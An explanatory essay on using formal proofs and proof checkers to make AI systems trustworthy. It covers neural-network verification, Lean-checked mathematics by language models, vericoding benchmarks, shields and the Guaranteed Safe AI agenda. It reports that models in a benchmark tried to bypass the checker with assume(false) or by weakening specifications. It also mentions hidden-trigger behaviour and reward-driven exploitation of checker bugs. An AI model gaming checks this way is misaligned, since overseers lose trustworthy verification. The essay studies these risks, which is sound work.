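Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from earlier positions. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and over two million times as many as the transformers in the competition. Those transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of images correctly. The property to be proved was that an image keeps its label when each of its colour values changes by at most one step out of 255.

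Researchers have begun to apply verifiers to parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words to draw on. The proofs cover attention in the model's first two layers and hold only for small neighbourhoods around particular inputs.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verifies GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model. It checks how closely each layer matches a simplified stand-in that researchers use to interpret it, when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's set of possible inputs from altered sentences they had run through the model, rather than proving which inputs could reach that layer, so the certificates for the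 separate layers don't combine into a proof about the whole model.

They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. For those sentences, no verifier can prove that such replacements leave the prediction unchanged.

The number of possible inputs is also a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats a model as a black box has to try every possible text in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^47 texts that are ten vocabulary items long. A practical proof needs a set of inputs with enough structure that many can be checked at once, such as all texts that fit a certain pattern.

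The properties people most want to prove are harder still to state. "The model never helps anyone build a bomb" needs an exact description of every text that would help, and nobody has one. The model also produces an answer one piece at a time and feeds each piece back in, so a claim about a whole answer concerns hundreds of passes through the network. (An engineer can instead check each output as it appears, which needs no proof about the network.)

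### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

The verifiers in the competition treat weights as numbers without meaning. Someone who knows how a network works might prove things about it with much less effort. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the method a network has learned from its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of this kind to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

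In one study, researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a network on all of them. This brute-force proof takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives the network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the 151 networks.

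The networks use a simple method. Each one gives every number in its input a share of its attention, and the share is about 3.4 times larger for each increase of 1. For the input 12, 50, 3, 49, the number 50 gets about 77% of the attention, 49 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost nothing. The network then copies what it attends to into its output, so its answer is 50, the number with the most attention.

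This explanation allows a much shorter proof. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the worst order and check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network produces its answer) and one other. It counts an input as correct only if the network passes the check on every such sequence that has the same largest and last numbers as the input and contains only numbers from the input. There are at most 64^3 combinations to check, about 262,000. The proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

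Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and guarantee less. One that takes 2^21 operations guarantees only 70.2%. Others of about the same length, which handle the unexplained parts of the network more crudely, guarantee about 0.0003%.

The bounds weaken because the explanation is only approximately true. In the part of the network that assigns attention, one pattern accounts for the preference for larger numbers, and it is about 620 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like noise. Because this noise might not cancel out, a proof has to cover the most harmful combination. If a hundred errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to cover a sum of 1. In a network with many layers, each layer can also magnify the errors from the one before. If each layer could double them, thirty layers could make them about a billion times as large.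 Gross and colleagues call these compounding errors a key challenge for the approach.

Later researchers obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes the need to write proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models, and explores using a second trained network to supply the explanation.

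Even a good bound of this type applies only to average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, without identifying them. If a few of them could be disastrous, the developers would need a different proof.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has tried to avoid the worst-case assumption. According to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC aims to use a deep understanding of a network to verify that it won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. The explanation of the network would be mathematical, but it would support an estimate rather than a proof.

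The basic idea, from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), is to treat two quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think they are related. Suppose the delivery robot overlooks a person only when two faults in its camera network occur together, and each occurs on one input in 1,000. A proof that uses only these two rates can't give a limit below one in 1,000, because the faults might always coincide. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If someone later notices that low sunlight causes both faults, the estimate has to rise, perhaps to one in 2,000.

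Christiano and colleagues call a procedure for this type of reasoning a heuristic estimator. It gives a best guess at a quantity based on arguments about it, and further arguments can change the guess. They distinguish this from running experiments because the estimate comes from reasoning about the problem's structure. They leave open whether any estimator can accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones.

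The two-unit speed network shows why an average can be easier to find than a worst case. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the first unit's average output is 0.5 and the second's is 0.125, so the average speed is 0.375. This calculation needs no splitting, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages even when the two quantities are related. Another layer of ReLUs would make the average harder to find, since a ReLU's average output depends on how widely its input varies as well as on the input's average.

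In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this by carrying more information from layer to layer. They track each unit's average value, how the units vary together and, for greater accuracy, how far their values depart from a bell curve. Their method runs no inputs through the network, whereas sampling, the usual alternative, runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results.

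On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of a fixed depth and small enough errors, a version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem covers units that compute polynomials, and the researchers expect it to extend to ReLUs.

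These networks were untrained and had random weights, which makes them much easier to estimate. Almost everything in them is noise, so few hidden relationships can violate the presumption of independence. The computation required also grows faster with depth than it does for sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, describes how the speaker's team moved to such networks after earlier work in which methods that look inside a model beat simple sampling. The team now conjectures that a method that exploits a network's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as random sampling. If that holds for trained networks, it would matter a great deal for safety, but the results so far are a long way from showing it.

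### When new evidence can overturn the guarantee

A rough estimate of how often each of two networks will fail helps people choose between them, even when a proven bound on accuracy, such as 0.0003%, is too weak to help. Estimates also suit rare failures, which are hard to find by testing. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion inputs, a tester needs about three billion trials without a failure. Because Wu and colleagues' estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers could in principle train a network to lower its estimated risk directly.

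But a proof covers every input in its set, no matter who chooses the input, why they choose it, or where the robot is. An estimate of one failure in a million applies only to inputs drawn at random from a stated source. It stops applying if someone who wants the robot to fail looks for low sunlight, or if the robot moves to a building with different light.

Training can create relationships between a network's units that the presumption of independence leaves out. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when ten of its units are active together, and each is active on one input in ten. An estimate that treats the units as independent would predict this on one input in ten billion, but if training has linked them all to a single trigger, it could happen on one in ten. Whoever makes the estimate has to find that link, and nothing in the calculation shows whether they have missed it.

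A proof can also fail if the specification leaves something out or the verifier has a bug, but people know where to look for such faults. With a heuristic estimate, whatever was missed could be anywhere in the network. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier estimates of rare behaviour for lacking any guarantee of accuracy. It proposes rigorous limits on the probability of unsafe outputs, which would be weaker than a proof about every input but stronger than a best guess.

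ARC is still pursuing explanations that would detect misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend. ARC's executive director calls this "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. Meanwhile, developers can use both methods in one machine. They can prove that the delivery robot's two-unit speed network never outputs a speed above 0.5, and rely on tests and estimates for the much larger network that processes its camera images.

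## Can a heuristic system do the work and a proof check it?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave safely, but people who use its work may not need such a proof. They can ask the model to supply a proof with each answer and run a small program that checks it. They then have to trust that program instead of the model.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules. It reads the proof from beginning to end, so its work usually grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. A search for a proof has far more to go through. If a proof language has 50 symbols, there are about 10^340 texts of 200 symbols, and an unguided search might have to try most of them.

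SAT has the same asymmetry between finding and checking solutions, although the gap may be smaller than researchers thought. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard form of SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the AI's output so experts could begin to study it. Even if the disproof is right, it doesn't show that P equals NP, so finding solutions may still be much harder than checking them.

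A checker can verify a proof regardless of where it came from. Suppose a language model writes a valid proof only once in 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent. In 5,000 attempts it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker rejects the invalid ones. The failed attempts take computing time, but they don't make an accepted proof less reliable. Contradictions between the model's answers don't either, because each proof has to start from the checker's axioms and can't rely on the model's other claims.

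This arrangement also avoids the theorems that limit what anyone can prove about powerful systems. Legg showed that a formal system can't certify sufficiently powerful predictors, but here the proof covers only one answer, not the predictor.

### One theorem from guess to acceptance

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Microsoft began developing it in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the final checking.

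*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses a short theorem, which states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

Their example begins with a bad guess. Someone notices that the expression is zero at x = 1 and x = −1, and factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, as x = 0 shows: the original expression equals 1 there and the product equals −1. If a model wrote this factorisation in Lean, a routine called `ring` would multiply out the brackets, fail to match the two sides, and report an error at that line. The model could then try squaring the other bracket, which gives a proof that Lean should accept:

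```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factor : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factor]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The first two lines state that the expression is at least 0 for every real number x that satisfies h, the assumption that x is at least −1. The third line gives the new factorisation, and the fourth substitutes it into the goal. The last line multiplies two numbers that are at least 0, a square and x + 1. The routine `linarith` uses h to show that x + 1 is at least 0.

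The search programs `ring` and `linarith` might contain bugs, but nobody has to trust them, because each outputs a detailed proof that the kernel checks. Lean's `sorry` keyword lets a writer leave a step unproved temporarily. A finished proof must not contain `sorry` or add axioms that assume the difficult part.

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the argument with the wrong factorisation and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead returned a correct proof with the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Lean certified the theorem and the new proof, but not the argument the model was asked to translate, which is still wrong.

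### From contests to research

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searched for proofs by having a neural network propose steps in Lean, which rejected the invalid ones. During training, the network learned from every proof that Lean accepted, so people didn't have to mark its work. In July 2024, AlphaProof attempted the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated them into Lean. It solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants had solved, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

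In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit. Asher (2025) noted in the Lean community's online chat that OpenAI's model did not use Lean or any other tool. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and two of its developers told Scientific American that they saw this as progress against made-up answers.

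At that time, most language models still did worse when they had to work formally. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, collected more than 5,000 proofs from the leading models of early 2025. It found that models were approaching human experts at judging proofs in English, but that writing formal proofs remained a major challenge. But people had to read the English proofs to know whether they were right, which is manageable for six contest problems and much harder for new research. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its attempts at ten research problems were hard to verify without expert review.

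By August 2026 OpenAI was using heuristic search and formal proof in sequence. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that resolve or make substantial progress on long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model first found informal solutions, using tokens worth roughly $2,000. People then prepared manuscripts with its help, and finally the model wrote each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten Lean proofs contain no `sorry`. AlphaProof had used Lean to guide its search, but OpenAI used it only at the end, to check what the model had already found.

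### What formality costs

Until recently, writing a proof in a formal language took too long for most mathematicians. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a rule of thumb from 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week. He applies it to the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026, a 166-page paper on whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. If a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, formalising the paper by hand would take 132,800 hours, or about 66 years for one person.

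According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that its model found the proof in about 88 hours and spent 17 more formalising and verifying it, which added less than a fifth to the time. Cook's factor of 20 is only a guess, and it measures something different from these hours, since a model can use many machines at once. Even so, the labour that once made formal proof impractical had become a small part of the project.

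The formal proof didn't confirm every argument in the paper, though. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that several steps differed. One lemma in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function to bound the derivatives of another, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker result. They say the Lean code is no evidence for the paper's version of the argument, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI answered that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

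### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

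About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The first serious error was found within a day of their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. Mint adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, some to repair proofs or correct statements.

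A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign on page 60 of a difficult paper, but a proof checker stops at the first step that doesn't follow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. There are hundreds of these results, and anyone who wants to build on one has to find a specialist to read it.

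However, a Lean proof doesn't show how a model produced a result. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a manuscript is readable, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

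### A proof too long to read

The largest test of the method so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. No human could read a proof that long, and Alpöge said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics around it.

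The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. The communities had confirmed that the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly this statement, and that the proof is valid. Programs could check everything except the first point. People had to judge that themselves, but the statement is only a few lines of Lean, which experts had examined long before the proof existed.

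Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks of all 175,187 files. He found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the theorems rely on. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that this kernel took about 28 minutes in Sutherland's tests and that Alpöge's project had lasted about six weeks.

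Using more than one kernel guards against bugs, which Lean has had before. This matters more when an AI system writes the proofs. Millions of automated attempts could find a flaw that no mathematician would meet by accident, particularly if developers reward the system for every proof the checker accepts. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked from an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

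Mathematicians were certain the theorem was true well before they understood the proof. Rubinstein began writing a human-readable account with the help of several AI models. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses, which he intended to derive from the Lean version. Mathematicians will want the explanation because they hope to reuse the ideas, but someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can do without it.

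A different dispute concerned the theorem itself. In October OpenAI had announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. The Lean code followed later. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless it comes with further properties. On this view, the checker worked correctly, but the announcement was misleading because it described a different result from the one the code proved.

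### Verified software before AI

People can prove programs correct too, and for decades they wrote the proofs by hand. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls memory and passes messages between programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and ran to about 200,000 lines. Testing had found 16 bugs in the code, and the team found another 144 while working on the proof.

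The finished kernel was fast. Sending a message from one program to another took 224 processor cycles. OKL4, a similar kernel with no proof, took 206 with hand-tuned assembly code and 756 with ordinary C. The proof did not yet cover seL4's fast message code when Klein and colleagues published these figures, but they verified it later. A proof does not slow a program down, because the checking happens before the program runs. Verified code is slow only if its programmers had to simplify it to make the proof manageable.

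The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Leroy reported in 2009 that programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a leading conventional compiler, at GCC's second level of optimisation, and more than twice as fast as those GCC compiled without optimisation. CompCert's proof took about three person-years.

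In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to eleven C compilers and found bugs in every one. The few wrong translations they found in CompCert came from parts the proof didn't cover. After Leroy's team fixed these, Yang's group tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no more.

CompCert also uses guessing and checking internally. A processor has only a few registers, the places where it keeps the numbers it is working on, so a compiler must decide which variables share one. Two variables can't share if the program needs both at once. Finding a good assignment is hard, so CompCert uses an unverified heuristic, and a verified routine then checks that no two conflicting variables share a register. If the heuristic makes a mistake, the compiler stops with an error and produces no program, so Leroy didn't have to prove anything about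 the heuristic.

### Verified code by language models

If a language model could write proofs like these, verified software might become cheap. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested whether models can do so in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. In one task, the program must add two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum of the two numbers.

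The benchmark uses three languages: Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which works on programs in Rust, a widely used language. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in most of the proof if the model supplies the right hints. In Lean, the model has to direct more of the proof itself. Each of nine models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Success rate | Solved by at least one model |
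|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 27% |

Counting a task as solved if any model solves it is reasonable here, because a developer can run all nine models and keep whichever program passes the check. The same rule would be too generous for a contest.

Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low score in Lean mostly to training, since models had seen far more Lean proofs about mathematics than about programs. The figures date from 2025 and are probably too low for current models, given models' progress in mathematics since. An older, easier test supplies the program and requires the model only to complete the proof in Dafny. The best model's score on that test rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, describes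 this as a substantial improvement in small, local repairs, but cautions that the test doesn't cover fixing a faulty specification or building proofs across a whole code repository. Most vericoding tasks are also small, with solutions under 100 lines, whereas seL4 has thousands.

The models sometimes generated code that would have bypassed the checker, so Bursuc and colleagues had to block programs that switched off the proof check with a command such as `assume(false)`, and prevent models from rewriting the specification into one that any program would satisfy. These tricks are easy to detect because they are visible in the code.

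Bad specifications are harder to detect. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the accepted solutions and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these cases, the proof was valid but didn't address the intended task. Suppose a specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The checker will accept that program, and running more checkers won't help. Someone has to read the specification and notice that it never requires the output to contain the original items.

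Many tasks, like recognising closed doors, have no adequate specification. No one can prove that a summary of a letter is fair, though a developer could still prove that the program that sends it never uses the wrong address. A proof checker can therefore make a heuristic system trustworthy in mathematics and parts of programming, but not for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

### Shields

A robot can't wait for a proof checker to check its whole plan, but a verified program can check each action. Such a program, called a shield, sits between a learned controller and the motors. It lets an action through if it keeps the system within a set of provably safe states, and otherwise substitutes a safe action. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied the technique to systems that learn from rewards. Like the separate controller that can hold the delivery robot to walking pace, a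 shield needs no proof about the learned controller it restrains.

Suppose the delivery robot travels at up to 0.5 metres per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, and chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. At full speed it covers 0.1 metres between choices and needs another 0.25 metres to stop. The shield therefore lets it continue at full speed only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.35 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes.

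The proof that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle takes two steps:

1. At the start, the robot has at least 0.25 metres in front of it, enough to stop.
2. If it has enough room to stop at one decision, the shield either brakes, which brings it to rest in time, or lets it continue because at least 0.25 metres will remain at the next decision.

Repeating the second step extends the guarantee to any number of decisions. The shield needs only a distance, a speed and a comparison, so it is simple enough to verify completely. It may also stop the robot when there is no danger, for instance if the obstacle is about to move away.

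In 2019 Richard Cheng and colleagues tested a filter of this type on a simulated pendulum that a learning program had to balance upright without letting it lean more than 1 radian, about 57 degrees. Two standard learning programs repeatedly exceeded this limit during training. With the filter, both always stayed within it and learned to balance in fewer attempts. The researchers had deliberately given the filter a poor model, in which the pendulum's mass and length were each 40% too high. The filter estimated the resulting errors from data and left a margin for them. Its guarantee holds with high probability if those estimates are good.

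The delivery robot's shield has no such margin. If the floor is wet and the brakes work only half as well, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. The shield still lets it continue when it is 0.35 metres from the obstacle and brakes only at 0.25 metres, so the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.35 metres per second. The guarantee no longer applies because the proof's premise about the brakes is false.

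## What must a safety proof assume about the world?

The delivery robot's shield failed on the wet floor because its proof assumed the brakes would work at full strength. Every proof about a system's effects on the world relies on assumptions like this. An engineer can list the assumptions for a corridor robot and test each one. An AI system that designs medicines or advises a government can affect the world in far more ways, and a proof that it is safe has to account for every way it could do serious harm.

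In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described how such proofs might work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. Dalrymple and his co-authors think that tests alone can't give enough assurance about dangerous systems. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

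### A gate in front of a DNA machine

One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories can have a machine build a DNA molecule from a sequence of letters. Most orders are for research or medicine, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus. Suppose an AI system designs a gene for an enzyme that breaks down plastic, and a laboratory sends the sequence to the machine.

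The specification requires the machine to reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or poisons, and to accept those with beneficial uses. Without the second requirement, a machine that refused every order would pass. To make the first requirement exact, somebody has to set a numerical limit on risk. For example, the machine may build a sequence only if its chance of causing serious illness is below one in a billion. Dalrymple and his co-authors would ideally leave such choices to collective deliberation, because they are decisions about how much risk a society accepts.

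The world model has to connect molecules with disease. Given the plastic-eating gene, it would have to predict which protein the gene produces, what that protein does in a human body, and whether it could spread.

The verifier takes the sequence, the specification and the world model, and searches for a proof that the risk is below the limit according to the model. The machine builds the DNA if the verifier finds a proof and otherwise rejects the sequence, even though it may be harmless.

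As with Lean and the robot's shield, the proof covers the output and not the system that produced it, so any heuristic system can design the gene. But Lean needs no world model and the shield needs only a few facts about braking, while the DNA gate needs a model of much of biology. The gate also covers only DNA orders. If the system designing the gene can talk to laboratory staff, it could persuade them to do something dangerous without ordering any DNA, so the guarantee would have to cover those conversations too.

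### Weaker and stronger versions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
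| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to state | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a test procedure that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proven limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A level 1 world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, and a level 4 world model is one proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Strong guarantees from the verifier start at level 8, where a test procedure can run for a limited time and then report how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 is a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. That is enough for a formal proof, because a checker of a few hundred lines can check a proof that is too long for people to read.

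The choice of specification determines how much the world model has to predict. A level 3 specification for the DNA machine might forbid any sequence that shares a long stretch of letters with a listed pathogen. A program can check this by comparing letters, with almost no biology, but it would allow a new virus that resembles nothing on the list. A specification covering every way of making people ill would exclude that virus, but it would need a world model that nobody has.

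### Modelling people without predicting them

A world model often has to include people, and Dalrymple and his co-authors doubt that anyone can build one that predicts people accurately and that experts can still understand. They suggest a nondeterministic model, which lists everything a person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case.

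The delivery robot's guarantee becomes more reliable as the model allows for more behaviour, but the robot spends more of the night standing still. Its shield guaranteed only that it would not hit a stationary obstacle. Suppose the model also allows people to walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the robot must stop before anyone reaches it. The robot needs 0.2 seconds to reach its next decision and one second to brake from full speed. In that time it travels 0.35 metres and a person can walk 1.8 metres, so it may continue at full speed only if nobody is within 2.15 metres. If the model also allows people to run at 3 metres per second, that distance grows to 3.95 metres.

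Dalrymple and his co-authors also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They want world models to include uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. They add that the most worrying AI systems would carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires that sufficiently accurate models of the world exist. But causing harm takes less knowledge than ruling it out. An arsonist can burn down a building without predicting which room will catch fire next, while a proof that nobody will be hurt has to cover every room.

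The remaining reply from proponents of provable safety is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is true, and explicit beliefs are easier for a regulator to challenge. But it doesn't show that anyone can make those beliefs accurate enough for a useful guarantee.

### The claim that proof is the only way

Two of the co-authors, MIT physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had gone further in 2023, arguing that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wanted AGI systems to carry proofs that they obey their requirements, and hardware that would run only systems with such proofs. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, could do what is provably impossible.

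They illustrated this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it, spreads it with drones and publicises the attack with automated accounts. In their plan, a proof requirement would stop the group at each stage. The design system would release only designs provably safe for humans, neither the laboratory's DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety, and the accounts would need proof that a human was behind them. Chip factories would sell only processors with provable safety checks built in.

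A proof rules out an event only where its premises hold. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had taken for granted. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed extending the proofs to the hardware, starting with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that come with proofs based on physics and reveal any tampering. Some parts of the plan are modest enough to build separately. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time, and sensors that erase their secret keys if someone opens them.

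### Three objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. Omohundro replied publicly.

Dickson's first objection was that proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. To prove that a virus is harmless, he thought, someone would have to simulate it in a human body for years. The leading simulation he knew of, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for two years would take about 2 × 10^18 times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple. If the available computing power doubled every year, it would take about 60 years to reach that level. Proving that a chatbot's answer won't spread disinformation seemed even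 harder to him, because the model would have to include human minds and society.

Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete rules for everyday conditions: the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. He added that engineers have exact models of fluids, materials and circuits, with design rules for safe systems, and that some scientists are already writing such models in Lean. But physicists can't yet solve the equations well enough to calculate the properties of an oxygen nucleus directly from the theory of quarks, let alone those of a virus in a lung. The equations also contain no definition of harm, and no comparable rules exist for elections or markets.

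The second objection was that even perfect rules can't predict anything without the starting state, and nobody can measure a human body or a city in enough detail to supply it. The closest thing to an answer in Omohundro's reply is his general principle that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to verify existing ones. A good design can make most of the starting state irrelevant. The robot's proof must assume that the nearest obstacle is at least 0.25 metres away, but it doesn't require the position of each chair. This works for things that people build, but not for the immune system, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

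Dickson's third objection was the record of verification in engineering. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The proof covered errors in the design's logic but didn't show that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cited attributed about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. Drones and self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash either, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money.

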